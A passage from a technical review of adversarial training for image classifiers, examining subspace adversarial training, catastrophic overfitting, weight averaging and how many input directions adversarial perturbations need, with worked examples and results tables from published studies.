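The program then computes the average checkpoint w̄ and subtracts it from each one. The t differences become the columns of a matrix W, which has one row for each of the network's n weights. This centring makes the principal components describe how the checkpoints differ from one another; otherwise, the first component could mostly reflect how far the checkpoints are from the origin.

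Principal component analysis would normally decompose the n × n matrix WWᵀ. For 11 million weights, that matrix would take up about 500 terabytes. DLDR decomposes WᵀW instead, which is only t × t. With 131 checkpoints, it has 17,161 entries, each the dot product of two columns of W. Both matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues σᵢ², which measure how far the checkpoints spread along each direction. If vᵢ is an eigenvector of the small matrix, then

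uᵢ = Wvᵢ/σᵢ

is the corresponding direction in weight space. The program keeps the d directions with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of P.

Suppose a network has only three weights and an ordinary run leaves four checkpoints: (8, 5, 5), (2, 5, 5), (5, 6, 5) and (5, 4, 5). Their average is (5, 5, 5). Subtracting it gives (3, 0, 0), (−3, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), and WᵀW is

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
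|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 9 | −9 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | −9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Its eigenvalues are 18, 2, 0 and 0. The eigenvector for 18 is (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2. Multiplying W by it gives (6/√2, 0, 0), and dividing by σ₁ = √18, which equals 6/√2, gives the direction (1, 0, 0). The same steps for the eigenvalue 2 give (0, 1, 0), so the two directions are the first and second axes. The first accounts for 18/20, or 90%, of the variance.

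### One update inside the subspace

Sub-AT now discards the weights that the first run reached and returns to w₀. For each batch, it attacks the images using the current weights and computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the weights, as ordinary adversarial training does. It then projects g onto the subspace and updates the weights with the projected gradient.

In the example, w₀ is (8, 5, 5). Suppose the gradient g on the first batch is (1, 2, 4). With d = 2, Pᵀg is (1, 2), the first two entries of the gradient, and multiplying by P gives (1, 2, 0). With a learning rate of 1, the weights move to (7, 3, 5). With d = 1, the projected gradient is (1, 0, 0) and the weights move to (7, 5, 5).

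The third weight has the largest gradient but never moves, because it was 5 in every checkpoint. Sub-AT chooses its directions by how the weights moved during the first run, regardless of which changes would lower the loss fastest now. If a good solution requires a different third weight, training in this subspace cannot find it. In a real network, a direction usually combines many weights, so nearly all of them can still change, but only in combinations taken from the first run.

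The columns of W sum to zero, so t checkpoints span at most t − 1 directions. Sub-AT can get at most 130 directions from 131 checkpoints, and it keeps 80 of them in its standard CIFAR-10 setting. Most of the reduction from 11 million dimensions therefore comes from the limited number of checkpoints rather than from principal component analysis.

### Settings and the run that has to come first

Li and colleagues use the name Fast AT for single-step training with a random start (FGSM-RS in the previous section) and Fast Sub-AT for its subspace version. For CIFAR-10, they train in the subspace for 40 epochs at a constant learning rate of 1, compared with the 0.1 that Li, Tan and colleagues used for ordinary training of ResNet8. The projection usually shortens the gradient and never lengthens it, so the steps are usually less than ten times as long.

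*Supplementary Material for Subspace Adversarial Training* gives the sampling settings. These are some of them, where GAT is another single-step method:

| Training that supplies the checkpoints | Dataset | Directions kept | Checkpoints | Epochs | Saved per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AT | CIFAR-10 | 80 | 131 | 65 | 2 |
| Fast AT | Tiny-ImageNet | 50 | 65 | 16 | 4 |
| GradAlign | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 131 | 65 | 2 |
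| GAT | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 201 | 100 | 2 |
| GAT | CIFAR-100 | 100 | 141 | 140 | 1 |
| PGD-10 | CIFAR-10 | 120 | 201 | 100 | 2 |
| PGD-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 120 | 201 | 50 | 4 |

Each total includes one extra checkpoint for the initial weights.

Sub-AT therefore needs a partial run of the training it is meant to improve, stopped before overfitting begins. Li and colleagues advise taking as many checkpoints as possible before that point, which pushes the sampling close to the collapse. On CIFAR-10, the Fast AT run they display collapses at epoch 64, yet they list 65 sampled epochs. They say the time of collapse can differ slightly between runs, so the run they sampled may have lasted a little longer than the one they displayed. Alternatively, the last one or two of the 131 checkpoints may have come from a network that had already collapsed. The introductory notes to their published code do not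 resolve this, and refer readers to the same supplement for detailed settings.

Even a few collapsed checkpoints could add to P the directions in which the weights moved during the collapse. Sub-AT could then move the weights in those directions, which it is meant to prevent. P keeps only the directions in which the checkpoints vary most, so the risk depends on how far the weights move during the collapse compared with the rest of training.

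The time of collapse also varies widely between settings. On Tiny-ImageNet, Li and colleagues saw it at epoch 17, so they sampled only 16 epochs. It came almost as early in the plain FGSM runs on CIFAR-10 that Pan studied. A run may also not collapse at all. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) includes a control experiment on CIFAR-10 that used the same FGSM recipe with three random seeds, and only one run collapsed.

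One can measure the first run's accuracy under a multi-step attack after each epoch and, once it collapses, discard the checkpoints from the last epoch or two, so there is no need to predict when the collapse will happen. In Pan's runs, the decline before the collapse took less than one epoch, so discarding that many checkpoints would probably be safe. An early collapse is harder to work around because it leaves fewer epochs to sample, and saving the weights more often within those epochs cannot show how they would have changed later in training.

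### What the subspace does for single-step training

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, a PreActResNet-18 trained with Fast AT ended with 0.00% accuracy under PGD-50, while one trained with Fast Sub-AT ended with 47.88%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to slower growth of the gradients of individual images, and they raised PGD-50 accuracy above 51% by also training on larger perturbations.

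Their Tiny-ImageNet results show more clearly where the improvement comes from. The network is again PreActResNet-18, and the table gives its accuracy under PGD-20 at the best and final checkpoints, with the same perturbation budgets as in training.

| Training | Source of the subspace | Best | Final | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AT | none | 11.90% | 0.00% | 3.5 h |
| Fast Sub-AT, 8/255 | Fast AT | 16.75% | 16.17% | 1.3 h |
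| Fast Sub-AT, 12/255 | Fast AT | 18.52% | 18.13% | 1.3 h |
| Fast Sub-AT, 16/255 | Fast AT | 18.79% | 18.22% | 1.3 h |
| PGD-10 | none | 19.84% | 14.18% | 15.7 h |
| PGD-10 Sub-AT | PGD-10 | 20.52% | 19.55% | 12.1 h |
| Fast Sub-AT, 12/255 | PGD-10 | 21.42% | 21.41% | 8.6 h |
| Fast Sub-AT, 16/255 | PGD-10 | 21.87% | 21.60% | 8.6 h |

The best accuracy of Fast AT was 11.90%, but Sub-AT, which trained in directions taken from the first 16 epochs of that run, reached 16.75%. Sub-AT therefore did more than recover a good checkpoint from the first run. The comparison slightly favors Sub-AT, though, because Fast AT collapsed long before epochs 50 and 80, when the ordinary runs lower their learning rate, which usually improves accuracy. Li, Tan and colleagues suggested that a subspace gives a similar benefit by filtering noise out of the updates, so some of the gain of nearly five points may come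 from less noise rather than from preventing the collapse.

The quality of the first run also matters. With the same attack and a training budget of 16/255, Fast Sub-AT's best accuracy was 18.79% in the subspace from Fast AT and 21.87% in the one from PGD-10. The PGD-10 subspace had 120 directions instead of 50 and came from 50 epochs instead of 16, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of better adversarial examples in the first run. Still, single-step training can make good use of directions found by a stronger method. In the PGD-10 subspace, Fast Sub-AT even beat PGD-10 Sub-AT, although its larger training budget may explain that.

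Li and colleagues label the last two rows of this table as PGD-10 training in their own table, but in their text they call the better of the two Fast Sub-AT. The training times support the label in the text. A hundred epochs of PGD-10 took 15.7 hours, so the 50 sampled epochs should take 7.85. Twenty single-step epochs in the subspace would add 0.7 hours, for a total of 8.55, close to the reported 8.6. Twenty PGD-10 epochs would instead bring the total to about 11 hours.

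These Tiny-ImageNet figures rest on PGD-20 alone, an attack that can overstate robustness.

### What the subspace does for multi-step training

Multi-step training does not normally collapse, but it can overfit, and training in the subspace removed almost all of this robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18. PGD-20 accuracy fell from 51.09% at the best checkpoint to 42.92% at the end of ordinary multi-step training. With Sub-AT, it fell from 52.79% to 52.31%, so the final accuracy was 9.39 points higher.

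Anyone who keeps the best checkpoint already avoids most of that loss, so the relevant gain is the smaller one between the two best checkpoints. It is 1.70 points under PGD-20. Li and colleagues also tested multi-step Sub-AT with AutoAttack, for budgets in both norms:

| Dataset and norm | Ordinary, best | Ordinary, final | Sub-AT, best | Sub-AT, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 47.29% | 41.08% | 48.37% | 47.88% |
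| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 65.66% | 63.93% | 66.99% | 67.15% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 22.83% | 18.12% | 23.89% | 23.83% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 36.91% | 32.70% | 38.14% | 37.84% |

Sub-AT gains between 3.2 and 6.8 points at the final checkpoint and between 1.1 and 1.3 at the best checkpoint, so most of its advantage is over a network that has been trained for too long. The smaller gain appears in all four settings, but the results include no measure of variation between runs. In the second row, Sub-AT's final checkpoint is slightly better than its "best" one, so Li and colleagues evidently did not choose the best checkpoint by AutoAttack accuracy.

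Li and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, at 8/255. With ordinary adversarial training, accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 53.26% at the best checkpoint to 46.70% at the final one on CIFAR-10, and from 29.44% to 23.26% on CIFAR-100. With Sub-AT, it fell by less than 0.4 points on both datasets, from 55.14% to 54.75% on CIFAR-10 and from 31.07% to 30.69% on CIFAR-100. Sub-AT's gains at the best checkpoint were 1.88 and 1.63 points, slightly more than PreActResNet-18 gained under AutoAttack, though PGD-20 is the weaker test.

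Averaging the weights during training might achieve much of this with far less computation, since it needs neither a decomposition nor a second run. It reaches a point like w̄, the average of all the checkpoints, which lies in the region that Sub-AT searches except for any component along the discarded directions. In the three-weight example, the average (5, 5, 5) is three units from the starting point (8, 5, 5) along the first axis. Weight averaging added about six points to the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training in Pan and Yao's benchmark, but their baseline was weaker than the 47.29% in the table above and their training recipe was different, so this gain is not directly comparable with Sub-AT's. The AutoAttack and WideResNet comparisons for Sub-AT do not include ordinary training with averaged weights, so they do not establish whether searching the subspace finds better weights than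 averaging does.

Newer single-step methods have surpassed these results. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports 49.62% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from training with an attack adapted to norms other than ℓ∞, and Pan reports 50.45% for ResNet-18, averaged over four runs. Both exceed multi-step Sub-AT's 48.37%, though they also benefit from changes to the loss that Sub-AT doesn't use.

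Pan's method also changes the weights directly, but it does not restrict the directions in which they can move. It keeps a moving average of the weights during training and measures PGD-10 accuracy on validation images after each epoch. When this accuracy falls too far below its previous best, the method resets the network to the average. It can therefore respond after a collapse has happened, whereas Sub-AT needs checkpoints from before the collapse. The reset does not work with plain FGSM training, because the average eventually collapses too. Pan's method needs a loss that keeps the average robust, and three forward passes per update, whereas Sub-AT works with the unmodified Fast AT loss.

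### Time and memory

The times in the Tiny-ImageNet table include the first run, which collects the checkpoints. Fast AT took 3.5 hours for 100 epochs, or 0.035 hours per epoch. Fast Sub-AT used 16 epochs to collect checkpoints and 20 in the subspace. At the same rate, those 36 epochs would take 1.26 hours. Li and colleagues report 1.3, so the decomposition and projections seem to add very little time. Fast Sub-AT is faster than Fast AT because it trains for fewer epochs. PGD-10 took about twelve times as long as Fast Sub-AT, partly because it also trained for more epochs.

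On CIFAR-10, Fast Sub-AT uses 65 epochs for the checkpoints and 40 in the subspace. At two forward-backward pairs per batch, this takes about 82,000 pairs, close to the 78,000 for 100 epochs of plain FGSM training. Multi-step Sub-AT saves less time because its first run already uses many slow epochs. On Tiny-ImageNet it took 12.1 hours, compared with 15.7 for ordinary PGD-10 training. The 12.1 hours is about an hour more than 70 epochs of PGD-10 should take.

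Memory is a larger obstacle. At four bytes per weight, one checkpoint of PreActResNet-18 is about 45 megabytes. The 131 checkpoints take up 5.9 gigabytes, and the 80 directions in P, which the program uses at every update, take up 3.6 gigabytes. WideResNet-28-10 has about 36.5 million weights, so 120 directions for it would need 17.5 gigabytes, not counting the network's activations and gradients.

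Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Scalable Model Soup on a Single GPU*, describe memory as a general limitation of subspace training. They worked on combining many fine-tuned copies of a network into one. An earlier method needed more than 200 gigabytes of memory to do this for 72 copies. Their method loads a few copies at a time, updates only the coordinates that belong to those copies, and then loads others, which cut memory use by a factor of more than 13. They did not apply it to adversarial training, but the calculation is similar. Each coordinate in Sub-AT's Pᵀg is the dot product of the gradient with one direction, so a program could also compute these coordinates in small groups, although moving directions in and out of memory would take extra time.

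### How many directions to keep

When Li and colleagues varied d from 50 to 100 for Fast Sub-AT on CIFAR-10, the best accuracy under PGD-20 changed by less than one percentage point. So d needs little tuning within this range.

However, the range is narrow, and even the smallest setting keeps 50 of at most 130 available directions. In the ResNet8 experiment, five directions were enough to cover over 90% of the variance between checkpoints. If adversarial training behaves similarly, the directions between the 50th and the 100th describe only tiny differences, so adding or removing them would hardly matter. A test with 5, 10 or 20 directions would show much better how few directions the network needs to learn to be robust.

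Larger values of d would test the opposite risk. A subspace with more directions follows the first run more closely, including its small and possibly harmful movements, and gives the weights more ways to reach a collapsed solution. The experiment records only the best accuracy in each subspace, so it would not show a collapse later in training.

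## Why confining the weights prevents the collapse

Li and colleagues confined the weights because of what they observed in individual training images during a collapse. Each image in a batch has its own gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and the optimiser uses the average of these gradients. A small average can mean that all the gradients are small, or that they are large and cancel out. For example, two images with gradients (3, 0) and (−3, 0) have an average gradient of zero, although each gradient has length 3.

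### A jump in the gradients of single images

To tell these cases apart, Li and colleagues tracked the average length of the individual gradients in a fixed batch of 256 images while they trained PreActResNet-18 with Fast AT. The average stayed almost constant until epoch 64, then rose sharply in the same epoch that accuracy under PGD-20 fell to zero. In their account, the network first learns features that help with both clean and attacked images, then starts to fit the perturbations of individual training images, which requires large and erratic changes to the weights. They saw a similar rise during robust overfitting in multi-step training and inferred that the two kinds of overfitting are essentially alike.

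These measurements show that the gradients grow as robustness falls, but they don't show that this growth causes the fall. A collapsed network may have large gradients because its loss has become more sensitive to the weights. In *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time and found that the loss varied much more after a collapse than before it, especially for the early layers.

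Li and colleagues came closest to a causal test when they repeated epoch 64 with the learning rate lowered from 0.1 to 0.01. The gradients grew less, and the collapse was delayed but not prevented. This doesn't establish the cause, because shorter steps would delay the collapse under almost any explanation that involves movement of the weights. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that a small learning rate late in training makes overfitting more likely. Perhaps a small rate reduces how far the weights move in one epoch but lets the network fit the training data more closely over many. Learning-rate schedules don't reliably prevent the collapse either. With a cyclic schedule, Fast AT completed 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 without collapsing, but it collapsed on CIFAR-100.

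With Sub-AT, the individual gradients stayed small and robustness did not collapse. Projection shortens the optimiser's step but does not guarantee small gradients, because the gradients depend on where the weights are. The result therefore suggests that the part of the subspace that training explores contains few places with large gradients.

Two other results suggest that restricting the weights prevents the collapse. Sub-AT worked over a wide range of learning rates, so its success does not seem to depend on a small learning rate. It also stayed robust when Li and colleagues lengthened the FGSM step to 16/255, although steps above 12/255 can make ordinary Fast AT collapse at the same budget.

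### Two copies of the weights

Li and colleagues measured how steep the loss becomes during a collapse. Pan instead studied where the weights go. In the plain FGSM runs described earlier, Pan saved two copies of the network every 100 batches: the current weights w and their exponential moving average w̄. The program updates this average after each batch by

w̄ ← 0.9995·w̄ + 0.0005·w.

Over the 100 batches in which the PGD-10 accuracy of w fell from 44% to 11%, the accuracy of w̄ stayed at 44–46%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell to zero for w but stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 for w̄.

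The slow update of the average explains part of this difference. After 100 updates, the weights from those updates make up only 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, of the average, so the average could hardly have followed them. The longer runs that Pan and Yao released with their benchmark are more informative. Of 11 CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed, the average also collapsed in four, between 6 and 24 epochs later. In the other seven, it stayed robust until training ended at epoch 100, though a run that collapses late leaves little time for its average to collapse too. On CIFAR-100, the average collapsed in all nine runs for which Pan could recover the timing, 1 to 29 epochs later.

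### Blind directions

Pan then examined the straight line between the two copies,

w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄),

which runs from the average at α = 0 to the current weights at α = 1. There were 12 such lines, six from before the collapse and six from after it. At each point, Pan computed new FGSM perturbations and measured the training loss, which varied by no more than 7.5% of its level on any line. On the six lines from after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69–77% of its starting value, with a sharp bend at α between 0.6 and 0.8. No barrier of high training loss separates the robust weights from the collapsed ones, and the collapsed weights do not have a better training loss.

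Pan calls a direction v in weight space "blind" if moving a distance α along it changes the training loss by at most aα and robust accuracy by at least bα, where b is much larger than a. On the measured lines, b was about ten times a, with each change taken relative to its starting level. Most of the robustness remains after the first half of each line, so the lines fit the definition only over their full length.

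Pan's example of a blind direction is a change to the last layer that widens the lead of the correct class without changing any label. With two classes and a lead of m, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to m has size 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is 0.12 for a lead of 2 and 0.00005 for a lead of 10. At a large lead, the loss barely responds to further changes, so an attack with few steps stalls, though a longer attack can still reach the boundary. Pan offers this as a sketch and does not claim to have proved that such directions exist in full-sized networks.

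The training loss here is the loss on FGSM images. It stays low along the line because FGSM no longer finds images that fool the network. The loss under the worst permitted perturbations must rise, since PGD finds far more errors there. Pan's account is therefore compatible with explanations that attribute the collapse to the attack, because moving the weights in a given direction can raise the loss in PGD training but not in FGSM training. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* supports this reading with an experiment in which plain FGSM training could recover from a collapse if it switched to PGD for a few batches.

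Pan summarises the dynamics in three informal propositions:

- Training barely resists movement along a blind direction. The expected step along v is −η⟨∇L, v⟩, where η is the learning rate and ⟨∇L, v⟩ is the slope of the training loss along v. If that slope is close to zero, the weights drift with the noise from the random choice of batches.
- Averaging suppresses the drift. If the displacement along v is stationary, with no persistent bias, the mean square of its running average shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T updates, while that of the current displacement grows in proportion to T.
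- Replacing w with w̄ is safe. It discards the accumulated drift, restores most of the robustness and changes the training loss very little.

The proposition about averaging is too strong as stated. A stationary displacement does not grow with T, and one that does grow this way is a random walk, whose average also grows. After 100 independent steps with a mean square of 1, the mean-square displacement is 100 for the walk and about 34 for the average of its positions. Averaging therefore reduces the mean square only to about a third, rather than almost to zero. This may still be enough to preserve robustness, because the network can move some distance in these directions before losing it.

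Pan finds that plain FGSM training violates the assumption of no persistent bias, because the weights drift steadily in one direction and eventually shift the average too. The most detailed evidence for blind drift, the paired checkpoints and all 12 lines, comes from plain FGSM training, so batch noise alone cannot explain the drift in those runs. A slight slope in the training loss, acting over thousands of batches, could explain it, but Pan did not measure whether there was one.

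### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan's method from the previous section resets the weights to w̄ when validation PGD-10 accuracy falls more than 8 points below its best value. The largest dip in 600 epochs of healthy training was 6.5 points, while every observed collapse began with a dip of at least 9.6. The program waits three epochs between resets and allows at most five resets. To keep the average robust, Pan's new loss adds two penalties to the cross-entropy on clean images, both on the difference between the network's scores for clean and attacked images.

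Besides the 50.45% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 mentioned earlier, the method reached 27.15% on CIFAR-100, also averaged over four runs. Multi-step PGD training with averaged weights did about equally well on both datasets but took about twice as long. A controlled comparison of two runs, identical up to epoch 18, shows how much the timing of the reset matters. The run with an 8-point threshold reset its weights in time and ended at 50.61%, while the run with a 10-point threshold reset them an epoch later and ended at 7.94%. When Pan reset the same run at epoch 18 regardless of any threshold, it reached 49.99%, so returning to the average prevented the collapse.

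The headline accuracies are weaker evidence about drift than this comparison. No CIFAR-100 run triggered a reset, so the 27.15% comes from the new loss. On CIFAR-10, only one of the four runs triggered one. Without resets, two of the four seeds had collapsed, to 7.57% and 7.48%. Resets rescued one of them, but the other reached 50.40% in the main experiment without a reset. Pan notes that adding measurements to a run changes its random numbers and can change which seeds collapse. This may have happened here. Four runs without a collapse are also compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

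Resetting the weights to their average fails when the average is not robust. With plain FGSM training, resetting gave 38.34% AutoAttack accuracy, about the same as choosing the best checkpoint of the average. Without the limit of five resets, the program reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs, each time to an average that was deteriorating. A version of the new loss that needed less compute, with strong penalties and two forward passes, never made the average robust enough, and all three runs ended below 8%.

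A continuous pull towards the average was less reliable than occasional resets. A weak pull failed in one of five runs because that run deteriorated too slowly to activate it, and a stronger pull ruined training. A collapse also does not always show up in validation accuracy, which stayed at 59.2% in one run without resets while PGD-50 accuracy on test images fell to 25.6%.

### Does the subspace exclude the drift?

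Sub-AT may work because a collapse requires the weights to move in directions in which they hardly moved before. The principal components of the healthy checkpoints leave those directions out, so projection removes every step along them, even if the training loss does nothing to oppose the drift. In the earlier three-weight example, the third weight was 5 in every checkpoint. If the network lost its robustness whenever that weight passed 9, ordinary training could drift there, but Sub-AT would keep the weight at 5. This explanation is an inference from the two studies, and neither tests it. Li and colleagues explain Sub-AT by the size of the gradients, and Pan does not discuss Sub-AT.

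The inference is plausible because the subspace has only 80 dimensions out of 11 million, so a direction unrelated to the first run would lie almost entirely outside it. But the drift may be related to the first run. Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which the weights moved most, and these could include a slow drift that began many epochs before the collapse. However, Pan's only early warning appeared 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, which suggests that the harmful movement starts late.

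The drift also involves much of the network. Pan found that eight convolutions in the last two of ResNet-18's four stages accounted for 58% of the squared distance between the weights before and after the collapse. Restoring the parts that had moved most raised PGD-10 accuracy from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse, so freezing a few layers would probably not prevent the collapse. Sub-AT might, because each of its directions combines weights from the whole network.

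Lin and colleagues instead locate the damage in the early layers. When they removed the largest 10% of the weights in the first five layers of a collapsed network, FGSM accuracy fell by 22 points and PGD accuracy rose slightly, to 2.65%. Removing large weights from the last four layers had less effect. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Pan's eight convolutions contain about 92% of ResNet-18's weights but account for only 58% of the squared movement. The remaining weights, mostly in the earlier stages, therefore moved further on average.

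Training in a random subspace of the same dimension would test whether the choice of directions explains the protection. If the random subspace prevented the collapse as well as the healthy one, the choice of directions would not be the explanation. Both runs should start from a robust checkpoint shortly before a collapse and use steps of equal length. A network confined to 80 random directions from its initial weights would hardly learn, so it would have no robustness to lose and the test would show nothing about the collapse.

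The other experiment would build the subspace from checkpoints saved during and after a collapse. If Sub-AT collapsed in that subspace but not in a healthy one of the same dimension, the choice of directions would matter. If it stayed robust in both, the small number of directions would be a better explanation. A check that needs less compute would project the movement of the weights during a collapse onto the healthy subspace and measure how much of it remains.

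### Does clean accuracy fall or rise?

Li and colleagues report that clean accuracy on the training images collapses along with robustness, and they take this as evidence that the network has switched to fitting perturbations. Pan reports that clean accuracy on validation images rises from 73% to 80%. The disagreement matters because, in Pan's account, the collapse hardly disturbs the network's behaviour on clean images.

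Part of the difference may come from batch normalisation, which both networks use. It rescales each channel of activations by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. During training, these values come from the current batch. During testing, the network uses running averages saved from training, and its outputs can be badly wrong if these no longer match the activations. Suppose a channel's saved mean is 2 and its saved standard deviation is 1, but the weights have changed and the true values are now 5 and 2. An activation of 5 then becomes 3 instead of 0.

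Pan recalculated the saved values from 4,096 training images before each of these evaluations. Without this step, the averaged network did no better than chance. Li and colleagues froze the saved values when they measured gradients, but do not mention recalculating them for clean accuracy. In adversarial training, the saved values come from attacked images. During a collapse, the activations of these images may diverge from those of clean images, which could make clean accuracy appear to fall.

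Such a fall would have to be temporary, because in Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for Fast AT, clean accuracy on test images was 73.13% at the best checkpoint and 89.93% at the end of training, long after the collapse. The studies also differ in the attack used for training, the learning-rate schedule and the images used to measure clean accuracy, and any of these differences might contribute. Evaluating the checkpoints around epoch 64 with and without recalculated values would show how much batch normalisation matters.

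Collapsed networks can have higher clean accuracy than robust ones on one dataset and much lower clean accuracy on another. When Lin and colleagues trained with FGSM-RS at 16/255, collapsed networks averaged 73.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 64.8% for a version of the same training that stayed robust. On CIFAR-100, the collapsed networks averaged 11.5%, compared with 39.1% for the robust version.

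### Weight averaging and flat minima

Sub-AT could also work because it finds a good weighted average of the checkpoints. In later work on combining fine-tuned networks, Li and colleagues write every such combination as

θ̄ + α₁(θ₁ − θ̄) + … + α_K(θ_K − θ̄),

where θ₁ to θ_K are the weights of the K networks and θ̄ is their plain average. Setting every α to zero gives the plain average, and other values can reach points outside the range of the original networks. Sub-AT searches among such combinations of healthy checkpoints. *Trainable Weight Averaging* (2022) makes the same connection, presenting averaging with learned coefficients as a form of subspace training and Sub-AT as earlier work of that kind.

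In multi-step training, weight averaging helps on harder datasets as well as on CIFAR-10. It raised AutoAttack accuracy from 21.44% to 26.90% on CIFAR-100 and from 17.04% to 19.77% on Tiny-ImageNet. Averaging could account for some of Sub-AT's gain in accuracy, but it explains less well why training does not collapse, because an ordinary moving average does not stop the weights being trained from drifting, and the average can eventually drift with them. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) also adds averaging to single-step training, but attributes the collapse to poor adversarial examples.

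Another possibility is that confined training finds a flatter minimum, where small changes to the weights do little harm. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2020, aims for such minima by solving

min over w, max over ν in V, of E [ max over δ in B(x, ε) of L(x + δ, y; w + ν) ].

Here ν is a shift of the weights, and V limits its size. Training attacks the images, shifts the weights to increase the loss on the attacked images, and computes the weight update at the shifted position. AWP was originally meant to reduce robust overfitting. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) points out that the evidence that AWP flattens the loss was only visual, which left open whether it does so in the worst directions.

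*GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines smoothing of this kind with another restriction on the weights. Multi-step training starts with a narrower network and adds channels along the way. A version that ended as an ordinary ResNet-18 reached 56.52% accuracy under PGD-20, against 51.70% with standard adversarial training at full size. The two methods differ in both smoothing and growth, so this comparison cannot show how much the temporary restriction contributes.

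In single-step training, a flat training loss may not protect against collapse at all, because the loss is already flat along blind directions. AWP shifts the weights to raise the loss on FGSM images, so it would tend to miss these directions. Consistent with this, when Lin and colleagues added AWP to FGSM-RS at 16/255, the networks ended with 88.5% clean accuracy and 0.00% AutoAttack accuracy. Lin and colleagues instead attribute the failure to AWP not disrupting the shortcuts, built on a few large weights, that let a collapsed network resist FGSM. Zhao and colleagues likewise suspect that unusually large weights form a separate pathway for adversarial perturbations.

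Lin and colleagues prevented the collapse by letting the shifts accumulate from one update to the next and making them strongest in the early layers. This gave 15.69% AutoAttack accuracy and added only 7% to the training time. Random shifts also prevented the collapse, with an accuracy of 11.22%. This weakens the idea that protection depends on blocking particular directions, because a random shift has almost no component along any one of 11 million directions. Perhaps a collapse requires many weights to change in a coordinated way, which any large enough disturbance prevents. If Sub-AT works by limiting that coordination, a random subspace should protect a robust network about as well as one built from healthy checkpoints.

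## How many input directions adversarial perturbations use

Unlike Sub-AT, methods that confine the perturbations choose directions in the space of images, which has 3,072 dimensions for CIFAR-10. Training against a few of these directions makes sense only if harmful perturbations lie mostly in them. If every direction were equally harmful, a network could learn to resist 30 of them and stay just as vulnerable in the other 3,042.

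The errors nearest to an image may lie in a small subspace specific to that image. A single small subspace may also serve a whole dataset, if the same directions are harmful for nearly every image. Both kinds of subspace differ from the data manifold, the curved surface on which many researchers suppose natural images lie. For example, rotating a photograph slowly through a full circle traces out a one-dimensional curve, since the angle alone fixes a position on it. But the curve bends through so many pixel directions that no small flat subspace contains it.

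### Random directions

Suppose an attacker may use only m directions, chosen at random from a space of n dimensions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how much further away the nearest error then lies. A linear classifier has a flat boundary between two classes, and the shortest way to it runs along w, the gradient of the score. An attacker confined to a subspace can use only the part of w that lies inside it. As in weight space, a random subspace retains on average m/n of the squared length, so the score changes more slowly by a factor of √(m/n) and

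distance to an error within the subspace ≈ √(n/m) × shortest distance to an error.

Both distances are ℓ2 norms. With n = 3,072 and m = 30, the factor is about 10. If the nearest error to a CIFAR image is 0.2 away, the nearest one in the subspace spanned by 30 random directions is about 2 away. With m = 1, the factor is 55, as in the first section's linear example.

The formula holds with high probability for flat boundaries and should hold approximately for curved ones that are nearly flat over the distance in question. Fawzi and his co-authors concluded from it that a random 1% of the dimensions is enough to find an error within ten times the shortest distance, and that a perturbation of that size may still be imperceptible in complex images.

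The penalty depends on the norm. The experiments in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) confined PGD to random subspaces of various sizes. For an ℓp budget ε, its success depended almost entirely on the single quantity

ε·(m/n)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For ℓ2, q is 2, which gives the square root again. For ℓ∞, q is 1, so restricting the attack to 30 random directions weakens it by a factor of 102 instead of 10. For example, if the subspace consists of 30 randomly chosen colour values, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can change each of them by ε whether or not the others are available, so 1% of the values move the score about 1% as far. Directions that each mix many colour values can weaken the attack less.

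### Why a learned subspace is more dangerous

Unless a subspace is chosen at random, its dimension is a poor guide to how useful it is to an attacker. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) calls a subspace "adversarially viable" if a non-negligible part of the classifier's gradient lies in it. When the decision boundary is flat, moving within a subspace perpendicular to the gradient never brings the image closer to the boundary, even if the subspace has many dimensions. But an attacker restricted to the single dimension along the gradient can cross the boundary with a perturbation no larger than the smallest one available in the full input space.

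Restricting a perturbation to a subspace increases the distance to an error by a factor of 1/√s, where s is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the subspace. For 30 random directions, s is about 1%, so the factor is about 10. An attacker could instead collect the gradients of many images and keep their 30 leading principal components. If those held half of the squared length, the factor would be only 1.4. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* gives a theorem on subspaces of this kind, spanned by the leading eigenvectors of the gradients' covariance matrix, and shows that they contain successful perturbations. How small such a subspace can be depends on how closely the gradients of different images agree, which has to be measured.

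### Around a single image

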